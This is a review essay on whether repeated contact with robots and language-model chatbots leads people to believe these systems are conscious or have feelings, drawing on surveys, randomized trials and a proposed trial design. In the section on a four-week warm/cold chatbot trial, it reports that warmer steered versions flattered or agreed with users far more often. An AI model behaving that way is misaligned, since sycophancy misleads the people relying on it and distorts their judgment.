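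People can also believe that a robot notices what they do, yet not care that it does. Nomura and colleagues, whose work Chin, Haring and Kim review, studied children aged 5 to 9 who had insulted, blocked or hit a robot. More than half said that the robot could perceive the abuse. Some seemed curious about how it would react.

### Robots that use language models

Cozmo communicates in beeps, and NAO's lessons followed a fixed plan, so a child could exhaust what either robot had to offer. Earlier talking toys had similar limits. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) describes Hello Barbie, a doll that recognized children's speech but relied on narrow, task-specific AI, and contrasts it with new toys that can talk about almost anything. On De Santis and Rizzi's account, the impression that these new toys have a mind should fade more slowly than it did with Cozmo, because their replies keep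 surprising people. On Macrine's account, it might not fade at all. We can't tell from the decline in the Dutch panel which account is right, because hardly any of that decline came from conversation.

Home studies of robots with language models have begun but are still short. In *ELLA*, Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed a storytelling robot with ten American children aged 4 to 6 for eight days. Parents chose four words a day for it to teach, and a language model used them in as many as four stories a day about things the child liked. The researchers studied engagement and vocabulary, not whether the children thought the robot could feel. Eight days would also have been too short to see a decline like the one in the Dutch panel, where scores held steady for the first two weeks.

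In *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), children designed an AI character on a website and tested how it behaved. Some returned to a character's earlier traits in later sessions, but the researchers acknowledge that their study cannot show how a relationship would develop over longer use, or what the children privately thought of the character. Far more people have encountered robots in public places, but *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that most studies of these robots record single encounters or pool different visitors together. Such studies may not show whether people come to see a robot differently over repeated visits. The paper also notes that much of this work predates robots that use language models for conversation.

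*A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot*, the longest recent home study of a talking robot, follows only five women, each of whom lived with a RoBoHoN, made by Sharp. They were aged 85 to 90, and all had mild cognitive impairment or a psychosis that began late in life. They said they enjoyed their conversations with the robot, and at the end four of the five wanted to keep it. Their scores on standard psychological scales did not consistently improve. People could want to keep a robot whatever they believed about its feelings, and those with cognitive impairment or psychosis may form such beliefs differently from other owners.

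## Surveys of whether AI users think it is conscious

Few people have lived with a robot that can hold a conversation, but ChatGPT gained over 100 million users within about two months of its release in November 2022. Researchers could soon survey large numbers of people about a machine that many of them already talked to. Later surveys followed the approach of *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024), which asked 300 American adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness, meaning feelings and sensations, and to say how often they used it. Of these, 67 per cent saw some possibility that ChatGPT had felt experience, and people who used it more often tended to give higher ratings.

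We would expect this link with use if familiarity led people to see a mind in a chatbot. But each person answered only once, so the survey can't show whether the use or the belief came first.

### How two-thirds came to say yes

Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 100, where 1 meant that ChatGPT "clearly does not have conscious experiences" and 100 meant that it clearly does. Colombatto and Fleming counted every answer from 2 upwards as granting some possibility that ChatGPT is conscious. Someone who finds the idea far-fetched but dislikes ruling things out might answer 3, and would count the same as someone who answers 98 because they are certain that ChatGPT suffers.

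For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming put the same question to 410 American adults in July and August 2024. Although 57 per cent answered above 1, the median answer was 6, so at least half of the participants placed ChatGPT at or very near the bottom of the scale. A minority gave much higher ratings, which raised the average to 21.5.

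Counting this way can produce a majority for almost any machine. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026) mentions a 2023 study by Scott and colleagues in which most participants attributed at least some consciousness to a robot vacuum cleaner. Reports of the 2024 survey often dropped the qualification. Live Science's headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, presented a possibility as a belief, and the University of Waterloo quoted Colombatto as saying that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality". Both claims are hard to accept given the later survey's median of 6.

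Answers in the middle of the scale are ambiguous too. Someone who answers 40 may think that ChatGPT is dimly conscious, or may have no idea whether it is conscious. Colombatto and Fleming describe the result both as a "possibility" of consciousness and as "varying degrees" of it.

Participants in the 2024 survey seem to have taken the question to be mainly about feeling. They might have had agency in mind just as much, because in the 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues consciousness was tied about equally to felt experience and to agency. But the 2024 participants also rated ChatGPT on 20 other mental states, and their consciousness ratings followed their ratings of feelings, such as fear and pleasure, more closely than their ratings of intelligent states, such as planning and memory. On average they gave ChatGPT 59 out of 100 for the intelligent states and 12 for the feelings.

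Participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing what they believed was ChatGPT's choice. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they were no more likely to take its advice. This is another case in which people's beliefs did not predict their behaviour, although taking advice about population sizes has little to do with whether someone would hesitate to hurt a chatbot.

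### Different questions, different percentages

*Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports a survey of 1,736 people in Poland that used the 1-to-100 scale; 74 per cent answered above 1. According to the abstract, older and more educated people were slightly more sceptical, and right-leaning people slightly less so. The abstract does not mention how often people used ChatGPT, so we can't count the study as a replication of the link with use.

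Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked for a probability instead. They told respondents that subjective experience means perceiving and feeling things, such as sights, sounds, pleasure and pain, from a point of view of one's own. In May 2024, the median American adult in their sample thought there was a 5 per cent chance that AI systems already had it. Someone who gives that estimate would probably also pick a number above 1 on Colombatto and Fleming's scale. The two surveys may therefore have found much the same opinion, even though Colombatto and Fleming's result sounds like widespread belief and this one sounds like widespread doubt.

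The Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in the United States lets people say they are not sure. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that 38 per cent chose this answer in late 2024 when asked whether sentient robots or AIs exist. On a numerical scale, these people would have had to pick a number despite being unsure, and most of the available numbers would have been counted as a yes.

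The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked thousands of people in more than 70 countries about AI in its Global Dialogues. It found that 36.3 per cent had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". This combines two different feelings, since a man might feel that a chatbot understood why he was upset about his divorce without thinking that it was conscious. The question also covers any such feeling people have ever had, which they may have dismissed a minute later.

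| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | 300 US adults | ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience, from 1 to 100 | 67% above 1 |
| Colombatto and colleagues | 410 US adults, 2024 | The same | 57% above 1, median 6 |
| *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* | 1,736 people in Poland | The same kind of rating, from 1 to 100 | 74% above the minimum |
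| Dreksler and colleagues | 825 US adults, 2024 | The probability that AI systems have subjective experience now | Median 5% |
| Pauketat and colleagues | 1,099 US adults, 2024 | Whether sentient robots or AIs exist | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |
| CIP | Thousands of people in over 70 countries | Whether they had felt that an AI understood their emotions or seemed conscious | 36.3% yes |

### The features of a reply that suggest consciousness

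The link with use appeared again in a South Korean study, *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025), which mainly examined which features of a chatbot's replies make it seem conscious. Three researchers scored 99 passages from conversations with the chatbot Claude 3 Opus on eight features, including knowledge, fluency, empathy, expressing its own emotions, and reflecting on itself and its inner states. Then 123 adults, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious it seemed in each one.

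The team analysed each person's ratings separately to see which features went with higher or lower scores. The eight features predicted the ratings of 82 people better than chance. Among those 82, self-reflection raised the ratings of 39 and expressed emotion raised those of 35. A display of knowledge was the main feature that lowered ratings.

The researchers sorted the 82 participants into seven groups. Fluent language lowered the ratings in one group but raised them in another, a difference that an average across all participants would hide. Kang and Kim (2026) returned to the data in *AI models as consciousness attributors* and wrote that individuals differ in the direction of a cue's effect as well as its strength. For example, one reader may take a well-turned metaphor as a sign of an inner life, while another may find it too polished to be sincere.

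Nobody varied the features one at a time, so their effects are hard to isolate. For example, a passage in which a chatbot reflects on its own existence is also likely to express emotion about it. Participants in the Global Dialogues gave somewhat different answers when asked directly. More of them found adaptive behaviour, such as unprompted questions that suggest curiosity, convincing (58.3 per cent) than simple statements of empathy (36.5 per cent). But CIP warns that people's stated preferences do not reliably predict when they attribute consciousness.

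At the end of the South Korean study, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that Claude 3 Opus had subjective consciousness. Forty-six per cent chose 4 or 5. Participants had just read 99 passages, many presumably more personal than a request for a recipe, so this figure is a poor guide to what South Koreans in general believe. Those who used chatbots more often tended to give higher ratings (a correlation of 0.31).

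### Why frequent users might give higher ratings

Suppose a man who talks to ChatGPT every day rates its consciousness at 30, and his sister, who has tried it twice, rates it at 1. His conversations may have raised his rating. If so, he would have given a lower one before he started, and hers would rise if she used it daily too. Trials that assign people to use a chatbot should also find higher ratings among those who use it. CIP offers some support for this explanation, since believers tended to cite things they had seen an AI do. One said that it had slowly changed its tone, which nobody could notice in a single exchange. But people are not always good at explaining why they believe something.

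He may instead have suspected from the start that ChatGPT could feel, and talked to it more for that reason. His belief would then have come before his frequent use, and making his sister use ChatGPT every day would not raise her rating above 1. This seems most likely for people who use a chatbot for company. Enock (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, reports that 64 per cent of those who use language models at least weekly very often use them for practical tasks, such as generating text or looking up facts. Believing that ChatGPT has feelings gives people no reason to use it more for such tasks.

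Some other difference between the man and his sister could explain both his use and his rating. Age may be that difference, because Enock found that younger British adults use language models more for every kind of activity in her survey, and younger people in the Polish sample were slightly less sceptical about consciousness. If age fully explained the link between use and ratings, the link would disappear among people of the same age. Education should have the opposite effect, since better-educated people in Britain use language models more for practical purposes, but those in Poland were more sceptical. Curiosity about technology could matter more than age or education, but surveys rarely measure it.

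Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questions to a second sample of 1,510 Americans from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. In this sample, 64 per cent had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29 per cent of the nationally representative sample. Yet only 11 per cent believed that sentient AI existed, compared with 17 per cent of the representative sample. The Prolific sample was also more educated and less religious, but the differences the researchers measured did not account for the gap in belief.

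Their analysis also gives a reason to separate direct contact with AI from exposure to media about it. People who read and watched more about AI tended to see more mind in it. Based on that alone, the Prolific sample would be expected to score about 1.4 points higher than the representative sample on an index of perceived mind, but it scored 5 points lower. Direct contact, such as having talked to an AI, added only about 0.2 points to the expected difference. Some of the apparent effect of using chatbots could therefore come from films and news stories about them.

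Finally, the man and his sister may not be judging the same machine. Someone who uses a chatbot every day is more likely to pay for a stronger version, or to have one that remembers his children's names. If this were the explanation, heavy and light users of the same system would give similar ratings, and a heavy user's rating would jump when he changed systems rather than climb gradually. The South Korean result counts somewhat against this, because frequent users gave higher ratings even though everyone read the same passages and rated the same chatbot. But they could have been thinking of the chatbots they used at home.

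How often people use a chatbot also doesn't show what they use it for. Someone who asks it for facts all day may mostly see the displays of knowledge that lowered consciousness ratings in South Korea, while someone who confides in it for ten minutes may see the expressions of emotion that raised them.

### Whether belief rose as use spread

If contact makes people more likely to think AI is conscious, the belief should have become more common as chatbots spread. The AIMS survey is the best check, because it sampled new groups of Americans before and after ChatGPT's release. About 18 per cent said in late 2021 that sentient AI already existed. The share was about one in five in 2023 (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*) and 17 per cent in late 2024. Sampling error alone could shift each figure by about two percentage points, so there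 is no clear trend.

People saw more mind in existing AI in 2023 than in 2021. But the Sentience Institute's example of this increase is the capacity to think analytically, which is closer to agency than to feeling. Anyone who had watched ChatGPT summarize a contract could have rated that capacity higher without believing that ChatGPT had feelings.

On the 1-to-100 scale, belief seems to have fallen. The share choosing 1 rose from 33 per cent in Colombatto and Fleming's survey to 43 per cent 13 months later. The later survey added the task about countries, but this is unlikely to explain the fall, since participants who did the task first gave slightly higher ratings than those who did it second (24 against 19). A stricter attention check might explain part of it. The researchers excluded 82 people for failing questions about what ChatGPT had just answered, and careless respondents will rarely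 pick exactly 1, so excluding them would raise the share who did.

CIP says that perceived consciousness is increasing, but gives no figures. Its question would tend to produce an increase anyway, because anyone who has once felt that an AI seemed conscious can truthfully say so from then on. The total can therefore grow as people have more conversations with chatbots, even if the chatbots become no more convincing.

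The flat AIMS trend does not rule out an effect of contact. If talking to an AI convinced one in ten people that it was conscious, and 29 per cent of the population had talked to one, the national figure would rise by about three points, which surveys of this size could easily miss. A chatbot may also deny that it is conscious. When Comșa asked Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026, it replied that it had no feelings and no inner life. She thinks such answers mostly reflect how developers train their systems. These denials could hold belief down even if the rest of the conversation raised it.

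### What AI researchers believe

Surveys of AI researchers roughly test whether knowing how a system works offsets familiarity with it. According to the three-factor theory, this knowledge lets people correct their first impression that a machine is like a person. Dreksler and colleagues put their questions to 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI already had subjective experience was 1 per cent, compared with the public's 5 per cent. Their average was 12 per cent, so some thought it much more likely.

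The researchers gave slightly lower estimates than the public. If contact with AI strongly raised belief that it is conscious, and knowledge of AI had no effect, their estimates should have been higher. Knowledge may have cancelled the effect of contact, or contact may have had no effect.

The researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2100 was 70 per cent, against 60 per cent among the public, and they thought it less likely that AI would never have it. But they drew fewer conclusions from what an AI can do. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no ability on the list that a majority of the researchers thought required it. As chatbots take on more of this work, ordinary users may therefore be more likely than researchers to see it as a sign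 of feeling.

In the South Korean study, by contrast, people who knew more about language models thought it more likely that Claude 3 Opus was conscious (a correlation of 0.34). This doesn't fit well with the Polish study's suggestion that people attribute consciousness to chatbots partly because they don't understand how chatbots work. But the questionnaire covered how language models are trained, operated and used, and an enthusiast could do well on it without being able to build one. Enthusiasts may have learned most of what they know from using chatbots, in which case their scores are partly another measure of contact with chatbots.

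AI researchers differ from the public in more than their knowledge of AI. Someone who works on computer vision may rarely talk to a chatbot. Researchers also have professional reasons to be cautious about calling AI conscious, since Google fired Lemoine after he argued publicly that LaMDA was sentient. A more informative study would compare researchers who talk to chatbots for hours every day with colleagues who have the same training but hardly use them.

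## Experiments that assign people to talk with chatbots

Researchers can test whether using a chatbot leads people to see a mind in it by deciding at random who talks to one and for how long. Surveys can't show this, because people who already see a mind in a chatbot may use it more.

The comparison group determines what such an experiment can measure. If that group never talks to a chatbot, a difference between the groups is an effect of contact. If it talks to a colder chatbot for just as long, the difference comes from the chatbots' cues, because both groups have had the same amount of contact. Researchers have mostly made the second comparison or questioned one group before and after contact.

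### A few minutes of exposure

*Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) describes four experiments with models such as ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. Participants rated a chatbot's agency and felt experience before and after a brief encounter, in which they either read short examples of its replies or talked to it. Ratings of agency rose after the encounter, and in some cases so did ratings of felt experience, according to the researchers' summary for general readers, *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (QOSHE, 2026). The summary gives no sizes for these changes.

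Reading the examples sometimes raised ratings more than talking to the chatbot did. The researchers think this is because many participants asked it plain factual questions, as they would with a search engine. The examples covered a wider range, including humour and unusual reasoning. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding in the South Korean study that displays of knowledge tended to make a chatbot seem less conscious. Asking a chatbot for train times every day makes a person familiar with it, but may give them less reason to see a mind in it than reading one good joke it wrote.

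Asking people the same questions twice could alone produce some of the change. Suppose a woman rates ChatGPT's ability to plan, reads several impressive replies, and then rates the same ability again. She can easily guess what the researchers expect, and she may raise her rating to oblige them or because it seems odd to be asked again if nothing has changed. Repetition might also lower ratings, as it may have done when Australian meat eaters filled in a long list about a second animal. To measure the effect of repetition, researchers need a group that answers twice and does something unrelated in between.

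The gap between reading and talking is harder to explain this way, because answering twice should affect both groups about equally. But participants who read a chatbot's best replies get a stronger hint about what the researchers expect, so their guesses about that could still explain part of the gap.

Regardless of the encounter, people saw more mind in chatbots overall if they had used them more beforehand or tended to see human qualities in non-human things. In an earlier preprint by the same team, *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023), the effect of exposure also depended on this tendency. The same replies could therefore impress someone who readily sees human qualities in objects but not someone who doesn't.

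Loneliness may matter too. In a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs found that lonelier people attributed more felt experience to language models but not more agency, and that this link depended on their prior exposure. This would make sense if people who want company pay more attention to feelings than to plans.

### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

People need more than a few minutes with a chatbot to become familiar with it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report two much larger trials, with 3,534 British adults in total, on what happens when people talk repeatedly to an AI that tries to form a relationship with them.

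The researchers started with Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download and alter. The model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, that made the model's replies warmer when they added it to these lists and colder when they subtracted it. They made five versions of the chatbot by adding all or half of the vector, subtracting all or half of it, or leaving it out. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had life experiences and gradually disclosed more about themselves. The cold versions were formal and distant.

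The researchers steered the model to be warm or cold because users can override written instructions, though these would have been simpler to use. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, the steered model's style hardly changed.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 stayed to the end. The researchers also decided at random whether each person discussed emotional and personal topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered their earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 people had a single session, and most answered a follow-up survey after about a month without further contact.

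At the end of the four weeks, participants rated from 0 to 100 how conscious AI assistants seem during interactions. Those who had talked to a warm version gave ratings 11.0 points higher than those who had talked to a cold one. Participants also rated whether AI assistants really are conscious, feel emotions, know that they exist, get upset when someone insults them and feel pleased when someone thanks them. On these five questions combined, the warm group scored 4.9 points higher. Most participants still did not believe that AI is truly conscious.

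How conscious AI seemed to people correlated only weakly with their beliefs about what it is (about 0.3), while those beliefs were much more consistent with one another. Many people apparently said that AI seems conscious without believing that it is. Four weeks of talking with a warm chatbot changed how conscious AI seemed to people more than it changed what they believed.

The 4.9-point difference is between warm and cold versions, so it doesn't measure how four weeks with a chatbot changes people's beliefs. The researchers asked about consciousness only at the end, so they can't say whether anyone's belief went up. The warm versions may have raised it, the cold ones may have lowered it, or both. On average, belief was stronger with warmer versions, and the increase from coldest to warmest followed roughly a straight line. If the line is exactly straight, warm versions produced ratings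 about 2.5 points higher than the unaltered model did, and cold versions about 2.5 points lower.

As the researchers made the model warmer, it also flattered people or agreed with them more often. In tests at settings slightly more extreme than those in the trials, the share of such answers rose from 37 per cent in the coldest version to 89 per cent in the warmest. Participants might have credited AI with feelings because it expressed some, because it claimed to have had a life, or because it kept agreeing with them.

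Enjoyment, attachment and the sense that the chatbot was a friend were all highest with the moderately warm version and lower with the warmest, perhaps because people found so much emotion from a machine off-putting. Belief that AI is conscious did not drop in this way, and the versions that led to the strongest belief were not the ones people liked best. In studies of contact between human groups, a rise in perceived humanity is hard to tell apart from a rise in liking. Here belief and liking followed different patterns, so liking alone doesn't easily explain the belief.

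### One chatbot and AI in general

The questions about consciousness were about AI assistants in general, not the chatbot each participant had talked to. Participants answered other questions about that chatbot every week.

| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Which AI | Warm versions compared with cold | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| More like a friend than a tool | Their own chatbot | 14.5 points higher | No reliable change |
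| Feeling connected to it, and feeling that it understood them and was aware of their thoughts and feelings | Their own chatbot | 10.3 points higher | Fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer versions |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | Their own chatbot | 6.0 points higher | Rose by 1.9 points a week, mostly because of the last week |
| How conscious AI seems | AI assistants in general | 11.0 points higher | Asked only at the end |
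| Whether AI is conscious and has feelings | AI assistants in general | 4.9 points higher | Asked only at the end |

The second row is the closest measure of how mind attribution changes as people get used to a chatbot. Its average fell by about five points between the first weekly survey and the last. Participants seem to have felt less and less that the chatbot knew what was going on inside them, although it still expressed just as much warmth. This is some evidence against Macrine's prediction that responses stay the same as long as the signals do. But the measure combines awareness with feeling connected, and people may simply have become bored. On average, they also found the warm versions less engaging as the weeks passed and the cold versions more engaging, so the gap between them shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth.

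Participants' view of the chatbot as a friend or a tool did not change reliably after the first week. They did not answer this question on the first day, so the data would not show any change during that week.

In the single-session trial, warm versions had no detectable effect on belief in AI consciousness (a difference of 0.9 points). Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated conversations before they generalize from one AI to AI systems as a whole. This is plausible, but single-session participants answered about a month later, while the others answered right after their last conversation. The effect of one session may have worn off by then, and the effect of twenty might wear off too. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

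We therefore still don't know whether familiarity with a chatbot makes people more likely to believe that AI is conscious. The main trial is much better evidence about cues than about familiarity, because people who had the same number of conversations ended up with different beliefs depending on how the chatbot behaved. People who discussed emotional topics also rated AI as seeming 5.4 points more conscious than people who discussed policy, and giving the chatbot a memory raised ratings by 4.5 points.

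At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them say goodbye to their chatbot or finish at once. Participants earned a fixed wage, so they weren't paid for the extra time, but 44 per cent stayed. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session. People also said goodbye to the coldest version unexpectedly often, and some of them felt worse about it afterwards. They may have been polite, or curious about what it would say. This makes it harder to take the higher odds after a month as a sign, as a relational philosopher might, that the chatbot had become someone to whom people owed a goodbye.

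### Three weeks of Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to a comparison group that played word games such as Wordle. Both groups were asked to do this for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days and to send in time-stamped screenshots as proof. In total, 155 people completed the study, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

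On days 7, 14 and 21, participants rated how much they agreed with 22 statements and descriptions. Some were about feelings, such as pain and love, and others were about agency, consciousness or how lifelike the chatbot or game was. The researchers averaged the ratings into one anthropomorphism score.

People who said on the first day that they wanted someone to talk to, support or company later anthropomorphized Replika more (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness was essentially unrelated to anthropomorphism (0.03). The loneliness questions were about lasting conditions, such as having superficial relationships, while the others were about what people wanted "right now". People who have been alone for years may have stopped hoping for company, and so have little reason to look for it in a chatbot. The anthropomorphism score also combined feelings with planning and liveliness, which may have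 hidden a link with loneliness. Jacobs did find such a link when he looked at felt experience separately.

Wanting company did not predict how much people anthropomorphized the word games (0.07), which suggests that those who wanted company were not just more inclined to agree with any statement. But the researchers only measured this wish and did not create it, so some other trait could explain why the same people wanted company and saw a mind in Replika. People who started out believing AI had more agency saw more humanity in Replika over the three weeks, which supports the suspicion that belief sometimes comes before use.

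Players anthropomorphized the word games to some extent, and the researchers suggest that they may have treated the game as an opponent. The questionnaire may also have contributed, because it asked participants to rate the game on sliders from "stagnant" to "lively" and from "apathetic" to "responsive". A player could reasonably call Wordle responsive because it changes the colour of every letter she enters. That rating would raise her anthropomorphism score even if she thought the game had no mind.

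Guingrich and Graziano do not report a test of whether three weeks of contact changed how much mind people saw in Replika. They report that the correlation between seeing a mind in Replika and wanting company was 0.34 on day 7, 0.45 on day 14 and 0.38 on day 21. These correlations don't show whether the average changed, because they could have stayed the same even if everyone's score had dropped by a full point between the first week and the third. Their data are public, so someone else could run the test.

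Even that test would miss participants' earliest impressions of Replika. They did not rate it until day 7, because they had not yet met it on the first day. Lemaignan and colleagues expect anthropomorphism to peak within hours and settle within days, so any peak would probably have passed before the first rating.

The study also bears on whether a chatbot satisfies the wish for company or sustains it. After one week and again after two, people who chatted with Replika wanted company more than those who played word games did (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week). This early gap fits the idea that a bond sustains the wish for company, but by day 21 the groups no longer differed significantly. In a follow-up four weeks after the study, only 22 per cent of those who answered had kept using Replika, compared with 62 per cent who had kept playing the games.

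People may lose interest faster in a more limited chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people had seven short conversations over three weeks with Mitsuku, a chatbot that relied largely on handwritten rules. Participants became less socially attracted to it and told it less about themselves over time. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, people who talked about their lives with newer chatbots such as ChatGPT became more attached to them. The newer chatbots were less predictable than Mitsuku, but the studies also differed in what people talked about and how often. We can't infer from attraction or attachment whether people thought the chatbots could feel.

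### Telling people how a chatbot works

If people see a mind in a chatbot because they don't understand it, explaining it to them should make them see less of one. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues showed 470 people videos that presented language models in one of these ways. People who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models than those who saw the machine or tool video. The team's later paper, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), gives the same result. The machine and tool videos changed how people felt about language models and how much they trusted them, but not which mental capacities they attributed to them.

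So it seems easier to persuade people that a chatbot has a mind than to persuade them that it doesn't. One likely reason is that most people already rate chatbots near the bottom of the scale for feelings. If someone rates ChatGPT's capacity for pain at 2 out of 100, even a clear explanation of how it predicts words can lower that rating by at most 2 points.

News stories may have less influence than videos. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), 529 people read about language models in either human or computational terms, and the wording made no difference to the mental capacities they attributed to the models. Participants rated ChatGPT above infants and animals for thinking, and below both for felt experience.

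Participants in these experiments received messages about chatbots but did not get to know one. A person who has confided in a chatbot for a month might react differently to an explanation, either because it contradicts more of what she believes or because she trusts her own experience with the chatbot more. A small study comes closer to this situation. After 22 people had chatted with a chatbot called Day, the researchers revealed the strategies they had programmed into it. Participants continued to describe Day as an agent that steered the conversation and had its own aims.

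Day's users may have kept talking about what it wanted because this was still the easiest way to predict what it would do, as with a chess program, rather than because they resisted the explanation. The explanation may even have given them a better reason to talk this way, since they had just learned that Day really was following a strategy. The study was about agency, so we can't conclude that an explanation would leave belief in Day's feelings unchanged. We also can't tell whether the explanation slightly reduced talk of what Day wanted, because no group went without it.

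### Effects on how people see humans

People who come to see machines as more human may also start to see humans as more like machines. Kim and McGill examined this possibility in the five pre-registered studies of *AI-induced dehumanization*. In an experiment that Guingrich and Graziano summarize, people watched a video of a robot either dancing or moving objects. Those who saw the dancing robot were afterwards more willing to accept inhumane treatment of service workers.

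One explanation is that the dancing robot makes machines and people seem more alike, so treating a person like a machine seems less shocking. But the result is better evidence about moral standing than about perceived minds, because a manager can approve of a gruelling shift while knowing that it will exhaust the staff. Participants also saw the robot only on video. People who had lived with one for a year, and no longer found it novel, might react quite differently.

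Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, asked people about their own minds. According to pilyoung's summary of the same title, 133 online participants rated their own capacities to act and to feel, and how far these capacities are unique to humans, before and after reading examples of ChatGPT answering difficult questions. Afterwards, they rated their own capacities higher but saw these capacities as less uniquely human.

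A tendency to give higher ratings the second time can't explain both changes, since one set of ratings rose while the other fell. But without a comparison group, we can't rule out that participants guessed what the study was about. Someone who reads about a clever machine and is then asked again how unique human thought is will probably suspect that the expected answer is "slightly less". The rise in self-ratings is harder to explain as an attempt to please the researchers. People may have been reassuring themselves that they compare well with ChatGPT.

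People can come to see a capacity as less unique to humans without dehumanizing anyone. A woman who learns that elephants grieve will think grief is less uniquely human, but she won't conclude that her widowed neighbour grieves less. If people begin to attribute regret to chatbots, though, regret may no longer work as a measure of infrahumanization.

The two long trials with a chatbot measured participants' social lives, not how much mind they saw in other people, and found little change. In one, using a warm chatbot for a month had no detectable effect on loneliness and social connection compared with using a cold one. In the other, people who used Replika ended up about as socially healthy as those who played word games.

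Some Replika users thought otherwise. The more they anthropomorphized it, the more they said it had affected their dealings with family and friends (a correlation of 0.52), usually for the better. People who played word games showed the same pattern more weakly (0.33), so part of the correlation may come from people who give high ratings to everything. Anthropomorphizing Replika more was also not linked to better or worse scores on the separate questionnaire about social health. Users who say Replika has improved their relationships may be right, but the researchers did not ask their family or friends.

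## How to test whether familiarity changes the minds people see in machines

The two long chatbot trials lack the comparison needed to show an effect of familiarity. Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to have one conversation or twenty. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned people to talk to Replika or play word games, but the word-game group rated the games, so nobody knows what they would have thought of Replika. A better trial could use existing methods, but it would need several comparison groups at once.

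### The effect to estimate

Suppose Maria talks to a chatbot forty times over eight weeks and then rates its capacity for pain at 20 out of 100. If she had talked to it only four times, she would have given it 14, so the extra contact raised her rating by 6 points. Nobody can observe both ratings, because Maria lives through those eight weeks only once. But if researchers randomly assign people to talk to the chatbot either forty times or four, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else. The difference between the groups' average ratings then estimates the average of Y(more) − Y(less), where Y(more) and Y(less) are the ratings the same person would give after more and less contact.

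Both groups have to rate the same version of the same chatbot. Companies update their products often, so researchers would do better to run their own copy of a model, as Kirk and colleagues did. They should also choose the main outcome in advance. If the question is whether familiarity leads people to see the chatbot as able to feel, the main outcome should be the felt experience they attribute to it. The agency they attribute to it and their beliefs about AI in general should be separate outcomes.

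The analysis should keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who get bored and stop. If someone deletes a chatbot after a week because it seems mindless, that reaction is part of the effect of contact, and leaving that person out would overstate how impressed users were. Guingrich and Graziano followed their preregistered plan and analysed only the 155 people who finished. Of the 28 who left, 12 had been chatting with Replika and 16 had been playing word games. The numbers are similar, but people may have left the two groups for different reasons.

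### A trial that separates contact from what comes with it

People in the high-contact group could talk to the chatbot for ten minutes every weekday for eight weeks. People in the low-contact group could talk to it once every two weeks and do a word puzzle on the other weekdays. That way, both groups would spend the same amount of time on the study and hear the same news about AI. Everyone would talk to the chatbot on the last day, so that it was equally fresh in their minds when they rated it.

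People who have forty conversations with a warm chatbot have more contact with it than people who have four, but they also see about ten times as many expressions of feeling. To separate the effect of contact from the effect of these cues, researchers could give a third group forty conversations, only four of them warm. This group would have as much contact as the first group but see about as many expressions of feeling as the second.

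Researchers could also assign the following features by lot:

- **Claims about itself.** One version says it has feelings when the subject comes up, and the other says that nobody knows. Both should raise the subject equally often. *Reluctance to Harm AI* describes an experiment on such claims, in which 394 people played an economic game with a version of ChatGPT that asserted it could suffer.
- **Memory.** One version remembers earlier conversations and the other does not. Kirk and colleagues found that people noticed the difference, but also that warm versions without a memory seemed 13 points more personalized than cold ones. Researchers should therefore ask everyone how much the chatbot seemed to remember.
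- **Technical knowledge.** Half of the participants take a short course on how language models work before they start, followed by a quiz. Everyone should get the same description of the chatbot, because Chen and colleagues found that presenting language models as companions led people to attribute more mental capacities to them.

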